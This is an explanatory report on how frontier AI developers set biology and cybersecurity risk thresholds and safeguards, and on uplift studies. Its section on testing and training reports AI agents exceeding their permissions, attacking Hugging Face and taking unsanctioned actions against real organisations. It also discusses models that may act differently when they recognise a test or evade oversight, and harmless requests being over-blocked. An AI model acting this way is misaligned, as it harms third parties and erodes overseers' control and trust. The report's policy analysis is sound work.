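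The Forum nevertheless recommends using this threshold mainly to decide whether to assess the risk further or add safeguards. Information alone may not enable an attacker to overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory or dangerous materials.

The threshold is also vague. Every company described the necessary uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge how much that is. It advises them not to rely on any single evaluation, but to look at several bottlenecks, including scientific reasoning, acquiring materials, troubleshooting, releasing a biological agent and autonomous research, and to consider how a model's abilities at each might combine. Nobody has yet established which combination of results meets the threshold.

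It helps to read the threshold together with others, because a model that is of little use to a beginner, who cannot judge its suggestions, might be of great use to a trained biologist, who can. Microsoft's framework, as the Forum quoted it in 2025, accounted for this by considering both the attacker's skill and the novelty of the threat. A model was Medium if it gave an expert some help with a known threat. It was High if it gave an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or gave someone with a science education meaningful help with a known one. It was Critical only if it helped an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known one.

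If crossing the first threshold only prompts further study, a developer that wants to launch can describe the evidence as incomplete while each new assessment is under way. OpenAI limits this risk by requiring safeguards before it deploys a High model. Google's process leaves the choice of safeguards until later, but it does not allow external release until a governance body has accepted the residual risk.

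### Where the three policies differ

**Novices and experts.** OpenAI's first level concerns novices and its second concerns experts. Anthropic's second threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading international programmes. The team lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, and the threshold is met if the model could take that person's place. Google assumes actors with low to medium resources at both levels, so its levels differ in the scale of the harm and not in who causes it.

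These choices mean that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's thresholds cover a trained virologist with little money who could use a model to produce a known pathogen much faster. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, and its Critical level covers an expert only when the threat is novel. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, while CB-2 requires both a well-resourced team and a novel weapon. Google's thresholds might cover the virologist, since "low to medium resourced" describes attackers' means, not their training.

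A model that helps experts this much will often help novices too, and will then reach the first level anyway. But it may not help novices if its answers are useful only to someone who can spot the errors. The people whose use worries a developer may also have professional training. For example, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, though this does not prove that the scientists wanted a weapon.

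**Known and novel agents.** Novelty affects which mitigations will work. DNA-synthesis screening might miss a sufficiently novel agent, and doctors may have no treatment or vaccine for it. Anthropic reserves CB-2 for novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Its plan for that level includes policy recommendations on early detection and response, because the company's own safeguards cannot provide either.

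Anthropic's higher threshold was broader in 2025. It covered moderately resourced state programmes, and a model could reach it by substantially speeding up their existing processes or by designing something new. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The current wording is clearer about what the model has to replace, but it no longer mentions states using AI to produce known weapons faster. OpenAI's Critical level can include known agents, but only if the model completes the whole process without human intervention. Google does not distinguish between known and novel agents.

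**Baselines.** Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold measures it against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines, like OpenAI's baseline of 2021, are fixed, which guards against risk creep. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold no longer states a baseline, although the threshold it replaced used online resources from 2023.

But Google does compare its model with others later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It may then consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own release would probably add little risk. A competitor's weaker safeguards can therefore reduce the safeguards that Google considers sufficient, although they don't change its threshold.

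**Release and internal use.** Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. To prevent misuse by its own employees, it relies on background checks and access restrictions, which it judges effective enough. It may also skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the residual risk. Weight security, however, also applies to internal use and further development, because unreleased models can be stolen too.

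OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. OpenAI introduced much of this after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The changes therefore deal mostly with what models might do on their own, but some, such as monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, could also reveal an employee's misuse.

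Anthropic's experience shows how hard this boundary can be to draw. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the company's own disclosure, that its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are not members of the public, but there are usually many of them, and a company may know them less well than its employees. The standard Anthropic recommends for biology covers people who use its products or steal the weights. Its recommendations explicitly cover malicious insiders only in the row on automated AI research.

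**Security.** For a model at its critical level, Google recommends "security level 2+", which is the second of RAND's five levels plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google favors strong security because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so a leak could be highly damaging. But it considers the attackers who would gain most from the model unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. Anthropic recommends about level 4 for CB-2 because it assumes a far more capable attacker.

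**Measures at the same level.** Two products at the same level can have different safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. On the test of biological risk knowledge, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of questions, about three times as many as GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI makes up for the lower refusal rate by restricting who can use GPT-Rosalind-6. An organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use, proper governance and control over access. Its qualified staff must review results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. Government bodies can use the model only for approved purposes in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

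Safeguards can also change when the level does not. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The threshold does not determine whether the narrower safeguards still stop enough harmful requests.

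### Restrictions on data and specialised tools

These thresholds suit a general model that a company offers through its own service, but many biological AI models are small, specialised and free to download. They may take a protein sequence and return a prediction, so there is no conversation for a developer to monitor.

One proposal is to control the data that such models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that a biological model's abilities depend closely on its training data. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify pathogen data by how much they are likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on them. Most biological data would remain open at the lowest level. Each higher level would bring stricter technical controls, and the paper also outlines a way to govern newly created data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls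 at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

In this scheme, safety measures depend on a property of the data rather than a test score. Institutions can therefore act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and the measures also cover small developers who have no safety framework. Computing power and programming skills are now widely available, so data may be one of the few inputs that institutions can still control.

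Classifying data is difficult because someone has to estimate what a future model could learn from a dataset, perhaps in combination with others, and the estimate may be too high or too low. If the level is too high, researchers who work on vaccines or disease surveillance lose time or cannot get the data at all. If it is too low, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The levels should therefore work better for new data than for data that have been public for years.

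A second approach is to rank the tools themselves. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the red group, their highest priority for action, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

For those eight, most of the safeguards in the developers' frameworks would come too late, because anyone with a copy can run the tool privately, where account checks, monitoring or a new access policy have no effect. The remaining options are to restrict future versions, control the data needed to build successors, and screen DNA orders and other physical steps. Managed access of the kind that NTI proposes is still possible for a tool that is not yet open. The index helps a funder or government decide which tools to examine first, but the right measure also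 depends on how the developer has distributed the tool.

A red rating also means something different from a High rating at OpenAI, because a specialised tool may be powerful and still be useless to a novice who would not know what to ask it or how to interpret the answer. An AI agent that can choose and operate such tools would make them more useful to novices, so a test of a general model should include the specialised tools that a user could connect to it. Google already tries to test models with the kinds of additions that people are likely to make.

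### Matching measures to attackers

In August 2026, RAND published a defence-in-depth strategy, which uses several layers of protection in case some fail. It matches nine mitigations to types of actor and to steps on the path to a weapon. The developers' frameworks start with a model and consider who might misuse it. Starting with the attacker leads to more specific questions about which step a measure would block and whether that attacker has another way to complete that step.

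Access controls can reduce the risk of an attack even if they affect only one step. Suppose that an attack requires expert advice, materials and successful production. A lone science graduate has a 60 per cent chance of getting good enough advice from an unrestricted model, and a 20 per cent chance of completing each of the other two steps. If the steps are independent, the attack has a 2.4 per cent chance of success (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2). If vetting keeps the graduate away from the model and reduces the chance of getting good enough advice to 10 per cent, the chance of success falls to 0.4 per cent, a sixth of what it was.

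A state programme that employs its own specialists might have a 95 per cent chance of getting the necessary advice with or without the model, so the same control would make almost no difference. A state also has more ways around the control. It could train its own model, adapt one whose weights are public, or try to steal a better one. Vetting is good at detecting applicants who have no plausible reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, but a state could give its applicants such a reason by applying through a genuine research institute.

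For the same reason, weight security should be judged mainly by how well it stops organised groups and states. Most of the benefit of stronger security comes from stopping them, because hardly any individual could break into a leading AI company. Measures that act after the attacker has finished, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments, work against any attacker, provided that they are effective against the agent used.

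The division between individuals and states isn't absolute. An individual can get past an access control by using someone else's account or an open model of similar ability. A state programme's scientists may use a commercial model because it is better or more convenient than their own, and a developer that monitors its users then has a chance of noticing. But a determined state can move the work to a model it runs itself, which the developer can't monitor.

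## Which results call for which measures in cybersecurity?

Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it. A model with that skill helps both attackers and defenders, so a developer that withholds the model from everyone also leaves flaws unrepaired. Cybersecurity guidelines therefore have to specify who should get access to a dangerous ability first, and on what conditions.

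Many of the thresholds refer to exploits and zero-days. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists for it.

### The thresholds at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity, as it does for biology, and Google has one. The table paraphrases these levels. OpenAI's wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which lists the members' thresholds as they stood in January.

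| Level | What the model can do | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model |
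| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards, an approved estimate of residual risk and a safety case before external release; a recommended standard of weight security |

According to OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for each model, rather than following a fixed list for either level. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI's treatment of Astra gives some idea of what the Critical level involves. During development, the company introduced isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, encrypted the weights and increased monitoring, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It also paused any work on the model that fell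 short of these standards. It took these steps before it confirmed, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

Google doesn't specify a type of attacker in its level, and it has no lower "tracked" level for cybersecurity as it has for CBRN threats. It recommends level 2+ for weight security, as it does for CBRN threats, but for different reasons. It expects that well-resourced states might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, so the benefits of stricter security would not outweigh the harm to innovation. This argument works only if someone notices the theft, because a state that secretly copied a model could use it for months before defenders knew they needed to adapt.

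Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy included a description of models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The current table of thresholds has no such row, so outsiders cannot tell from it which cyber test result would oblige the company to act. Anthropic has still restricted cyber abilities, most visibly in Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders instead of the general public. That decision may have been stricter than a written rule would have required, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to do the same with its next model.

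### What the Forum's members agree on

The Forum found variations of two thresholds in its members' frameworks. A model crosses the first, which is much like the shared threshold in biology, if it significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Autonomy matters because a human attacker can work on only a few targets at a time, while an autonomous system could attack many at once and without a break.

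Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step. Amazon's threshold is met if a model enables a person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta instead describes outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate-scale network that requires more than a password to log in, or widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

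Several thresholds depend on how well the target is protected, but the companies have no shared definition of good protection. Two developers could test the same model on networks that each considers well protected and reach different conclusions.

The thresholds also give little guidance on highly skilled attackers, such as groups that work for governments. Microsoft's framework is an exception, since its Critical level includes models that let a well-resourced expert attack well-protected targets in new ways. The Forum thinks highly skilled attackers may gain less from a model at first but could do the most harm. It is also unsettled whether modest help to thousands of novices should count as much as substantial help to one capable group.

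As in biology, the Forum advises developers to combine several tests but does not say which combination of results is enough. It suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning an attack, finding a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, or attacking a well-protected target by itself.

The Forum says developers should also weigh the benefits to defenders, but it offers no formula for doing so. One of Meta's thresholds includes this comparison. It applies if a model can find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Under this rule, a model that was too dangerous one year might be acceptable the next because software makers had become faster at patching. The rule fits how cybersecurity works, but a developer that applies it has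 to measure defenders' abilities as well as the model's, and has a commercial reason to be optimistic about the defenders. The Forum says companies shouldn't settle the balance of risk and benefit without policymakers and cybersecurity experts.

The overlap between attack and defence also weakens some safeguards. A request to look for weaknesses in a network may read the same whether the sender owns the network or plans to attack it. The Forum therefore considers malicious intent very difficult to detect, and says that effective screening often requires considering who is asking, what the target is and whether the help would remove a serious obstacle to an attack. Developers can also train a model to answer only the harmless part of an ambiguous request, such as by explaining how to defend against a technique but not how to use it.

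### Measures along the attack chain

In a typical intrusion, the attacker learns about the target, finds a way in, extends that access across the network, and then steals data or does damage. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain or attack chain, and a guideline can set different measures for different stages.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) sets out a method in which evaluators look for the stages of an attack that would take far fewer resources with AI, and defenders concentrate on those stages.

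In an invented example, a skilled criminal needs 100 hours to break into a mid-sized company and steal its data:

| Stage | Hours without the model | Hours if the model makes this stage ten times faster | New total for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the company | 10 | 1 | 91 |
| Turning a recently announced flaw into an exploit | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Extending access across the network | 30 | 3 | 73 |
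| Stealing the data | 10 | 1 | 91 |

The same tenfold improvement saves the criminal nine hours at the first stage and 45 at the second. Suppose tests show an improvement only at the second stage, where the model, with its safeguards off, builds working exploits for most of a set of recently announced flaws in about five hours each.

The developer could use classifiers to block such requests in the public product, and exempt vetted professionals. It would have less reason to block research on companies, because many people do this for ordinary purposes and it contributes little to the saving.

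The result means that defenders have less time to patch. Working ten hours a day, the criminal used to have the exploit ready five days after the software maker announced the flaw and released a patch, so a company that installed patches within four days was safe from this attack. With the model, the exploit is ready in half a day, and the same company is exposed for three and a half days. It now has to patch its internet-facing systems within hours, or switch off the vulnerable function until it can. Software makers can help by installing updates automatically.

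Unlike the classifiers, faster patching protects against attacks that use any AI model, but an AI developer cannot make other companies patch faster. A guideline could instead require the developer to report such a result to national cybersecurity authorities and major software makers a set number of weeks before releasing the model.

The table can also help evaluators choose what to test next. Once the exploit takes only five hours, extending access across the network takes up 30 of the remaining 55 hours, so an improvement at that step would help the criminal most.

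Hours saved are an imperfect measure, however. The figure of 45 hours greatly understates the gain for a beginner who could never have built the exploit without the model. Testing each stage of an attack separately can also miss a model's ability to link the stages, which matters more now that some models have completed simulated attacks from start to finish. And cheaper attacks do not cause proportionately more damage if criminals face some other limit, such as the difficulty of collecting ransoms.

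### Early access for defenders

A developer can give defenders a strong model before releasing one to the public. The defenders can then look for flaws and repair them before attackers find them with the same model or a similar one. OpenAI has endorsed this aim for Astra and its successors.

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic reserved the model's cyber abilities for members of its Project Glasswing programme. The division between members with early access and other users has so far lasted. *Frontier AI Explained*, from the security company Arctic Wolf, says that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, lacks the cyber abilities available to Glasswing members.

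How much defenders gain from a head start depends on how quickly people can fix flaws. OpenAI's work with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, gives a sense of how many there are to fix. Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, considers highly severe. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that they also developed exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. According to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, OpenAI built the Linux exploits under controlled conditions, and they allow someone who already has limited access to a computer to take full control of it. They do not show that the model can break into any Linux machine remotely.

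OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the volunteers and companies that maintain Linux. Without the patches, the maintainers would have been left with most of the work. If they could check and repair a hypothetical 50 findings a month, the whole list would take about six months. At a general release after three months, half of the findings would still be open, and many users would not yet have installed the patches for the rest. A rule could therefore tie general release to the share of serious findings that maintainers have repaired. It would also need a final date, or one slow maintainer could delay the release indefinitely.

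### Access for vetted professionals

OpenAI's Daybreak programme separates users into tiers by their work and the checks they have passed. The Daybreak Red tier is for advanced, authorised security work, such as developing exploits and penetration testing (attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers in November 2026 and planned to extend it to all approved customers in the tier over the following weeks. In the meantime, they could all use an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to Playtech, users of GPT-6 Cyber must log in with more than one form of identification and connect from approved network addresses.

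OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, but only Astra is available to the public. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known flaws in a controlled environment, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and Astra 42.4, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated only High, scored 32.1. The six-point gap between the two Critical models can hardly explain why only one is public.

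As with GPT-Rosalind-6 in biology, the difference is mostly in the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. A model for penetration testers has to perform many actions that would be harmful if someone else requested them, so OpenAI instead restricts who can use it.

Vetting has its own weaknesses. Applicants can invent credentials, employees can change jobs, and a legitimate security firm may employ someone dishonest, as the Forum points out. Even an honest customer may use the model carelessly. The TechRadar opinion piece *The waitlist is not the control* argues that a waiting list determines who gets access but not whether that access is safe. A developer could also require proof that the target's owner has agreed to the test, log the model's actions, and stop the model if it leaves the agreed target.

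Access restrictions also fail if the developer cannot identify its users. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, including Mythos and Fable. According to Arctic Wolf, Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were eligible, so it temporarily disabled the models more broadly. Defenders who relied on the models presumably lost access too.

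### The cost to small defenders

One objection to vetting is that it can exclude organisations such as small hospitals and town councils, which may have no security team to complete an application, let alone satisfy strict conditions. The Forum acknowledges that such organisations may lose access to useful AI, and that advanced defences may reach only those with ample resources. OpenAI also concedes that its limits on Astra will stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

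In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the new gap holds, open-weight models will match the September 2026 release of Astra between January and April 2027. Criminals could then use them without vetting, and small defenders would have missed the months they could have spent preparing.

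Small organisations benefit from early access even if they never use the model. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, a hospital receives the repair in an ordinary update. If the developer gives its best model to the maintainers of widely used software, a few hundred vetted users can protect millions of others. A four-month delay is then valuable if the maintainers use it well.

This reply is convincing for shared software, but weaker for systems that each organisation sets up itself. A council may have left a database open to the internet, and no update from a software maker will close it. AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for such errors in their own research platform, and a small organisation could benefit from doing the same. Other organisations may depend on old equipment that its maker no longer repairs.

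Developers could therefore vet security companies and public agencies that check systems for many small organisations. They could also give the general public the capabilities that are mainly useful for defence, such as checking a user's own settings, and reserve exploit development for vetted users. Because the open-weight gap may be as short as four months, developers should set a date to review each restriction. Once comparable open models are available, a restriction no longer keeps the ability from most attackers and may mainly burden honest users.

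### Measures during testing and training

The measures above are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an unreleased OpenAI model during a test. Later that month, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and it found that in ten of those runs AI agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic and a private cybersecurity tester have reported similar incidents, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

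Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but all the runs used the same challenge, so this figure cannot be treated as a general rate. The incidents still show that harm can occur before release and without anyone intending to misuse the model. A framework that requires safeguards only by the time of release does nothing to prevent such harm.

OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those in its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reports. If the company is right, it already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to its own research. According to Constantin, it also had not been monitoring the model, because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating in cybersecurity. Astra, the first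 model to receive it, was not involved in the attack.

Setting rules for testing is a circular problem, because a developer needs test results to know how strictly to contain a model but must contain the model before it can safely run the tests. Testers add to the danger when they switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI disabled some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI built into their models. It also deliberately gave the agents internet access, without explicitly telling them what they must not do there.

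Developers can avoid the circle by basing containment on a cautious forecast. For example, they could assume that a new model is one level more dangerous than its predecessor, and relax the controls only after tests show otherwise. A suitable rule would keep the model off the internet unless the test requires it, state which systems the model may access, and require supervision by someone who can stop the run. The rule would also apply to outside testers, since they may work with the same models and have fewer safeguards.

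OpenAI has adopted some of this. After the July attack, it paused some frontier training while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed, so a ten-week training run would take about twelve weeks on the same computers. Since an agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, monitoring cannot replace isolation. The Insider reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again in late September after further incidents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet.

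AISI's response suggests what a written plan for such incidents should include. It ended the tests, quarantined the affected systems, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Later that day, it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI also changed its rules for evaluations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

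Google's framework covers part of this problem through a level separate from its cyber level. That level concerns models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. For those models, Google also assesses high-risk uses inside the company and adds monitoring if necessary, but it doesn't require these deployment safeguards for further development. A model could also be very good at cyberattacks without reaching that level, and the agents in AISI's test did not need to evade anyone if nobody had told them what was forbidden.

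The incidents have also given developers a reason to measure what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. OpenAI now tests whether a model attacks systems outside its assignment, in an exercise modelled on the Hugging Face attack. According to Playtech, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93 per cent of the time without the extra safety instructions that OpenAI adds in use, and every time with them. Without those instructions, 10,000 similar runs would produce about seven violations, so a developer running agents at that scale would still need to isolate them. OpenAI also worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, so the true violation rate could be higher.

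## Do test scores predict how much a model helps a real attacker?

Test scores only roughly predict how much a model helps a real attacker, and they predict it less well in biology than in cybersecurity. By early 2025, a leading language model outscored most specialists on written virology questions. In a laboratory trial, novices using models of that generation completed the work about as often as novices who had only the internet. But so few people in either group finished that the results don't establish how much the models helped, and models have improved since.

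Testers have to use stand-ins for the harmful act. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, explains in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean having someone build a bioweapon. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and focuses on the gap between such tests and an estimate of real-world risk.

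In biology, the stand-ins range from written questions to hands-on work. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark, as METR (2026) recounts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory.

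| | Virology Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Written questions about problems in laboratory procedures | Eight sets of written and programming problems | Eight weeks of laboratory work |
| Sample | A model on its own | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a technical background | 153 people with little or no laboratory experience |
| Comparison group | Expert virologists without AI | Novices with internet access only | Novices with internet access only |
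| Result | o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks with models, 6.6 per cent without |

### From written answers to a novice's work

In the standard form of the Virology Capabilities Test, the test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list. Novices usually can't diagnose a failed experiment, so a model that can is a reason for concern. But the person who wrote the question had already noticed the problem and described it in technical terms. A novice would have to notice and describe the problem without that help, then judge whether the model's answer was right. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason benchmark scores overstate how much models help untrained people.

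Early trials found that language models helped little, even with written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate. It also cites a RAND exercise in which language models made no statistically significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

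Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with 2025 models. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Experts' scores were available for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could search the internet but not use AI.

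A fourfold improvement can still leave most answers wrong, as it would if novices went from 5 correct answers in 100 to 20. The results on the written questions also depend heavily on ten people. Some participants discovered that questions from two of the public benchmarks were online in full, so the researchers stopped using one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Such leaks would also have helped the people without models, which could have made the models look less useful than they were.

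The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice would do with the model, while a trial with novices can understate how well a more skilled user would do. When an attacker hands a whole computer task to the model, the model's own score is the better predictor.

### Why the laboratory trial is inconclusive

Earlier studies of hands-on work were pilots with ten people or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues. In one of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 people from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety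 classifiers off, and 76 to use only the internet.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They all received four hours of training in using language models, but no laboratory instruction except on safety. Together, their tasks represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

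Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of novices would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. The tasks were much harder for novices than the researchers had expected. They later calculated that, at the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

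The same result is more informative in percentage points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the difference between 10 points in favour of the internet group and 7 points in favour of the model group. This rules out the 10-point gain that would have triggered the specimen rule above. The trial therefore offers some reassurance to someone who cares whether most beginners can now do this work, but not to someone who expects thousands of attempts, because it doesn't rule out a rise from 6.6 to 13 per cent, which would double the number of successes.

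A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to detect that doubling four times out of five. At 39 sessions each, participants would spend a total of about 100,000 hours in the laboratory, and the models would be out of date by the end. Other designs allow larger samples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release model against internet access, with 527 usable teams of non-experts drawn from over 7,000 people invited. But the study divided the teams among four domains and three experimental groups, leaving an average of 44 teams per group in each domain.

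Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together to get more information from their data. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. A very large effect on such tasks therefore looks unlikely for the people and models in the trial. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task are evidence about the others.

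Other results also suggested modest help from the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. These 21 results are not independent, since a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

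The two novice trials both describe their results as uplift, but one measured correct answers at a computer and the other measured finished laboratory work, so they don't contradict each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison instead of using the word "uplift", partly because it presupposes a positive effect.

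### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the laboratory result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models will not help novices much unless they also get better at teaching it.

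In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND challenged this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). They re-examined the DNA-assembly task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on lab work. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

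The twelve people who succeeded were 41 per cent of the 29, but only 21 per cent of the original 56. Some of the failure therefore came before any hands-on work, in a step where the models often gave wrong advice. The team found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

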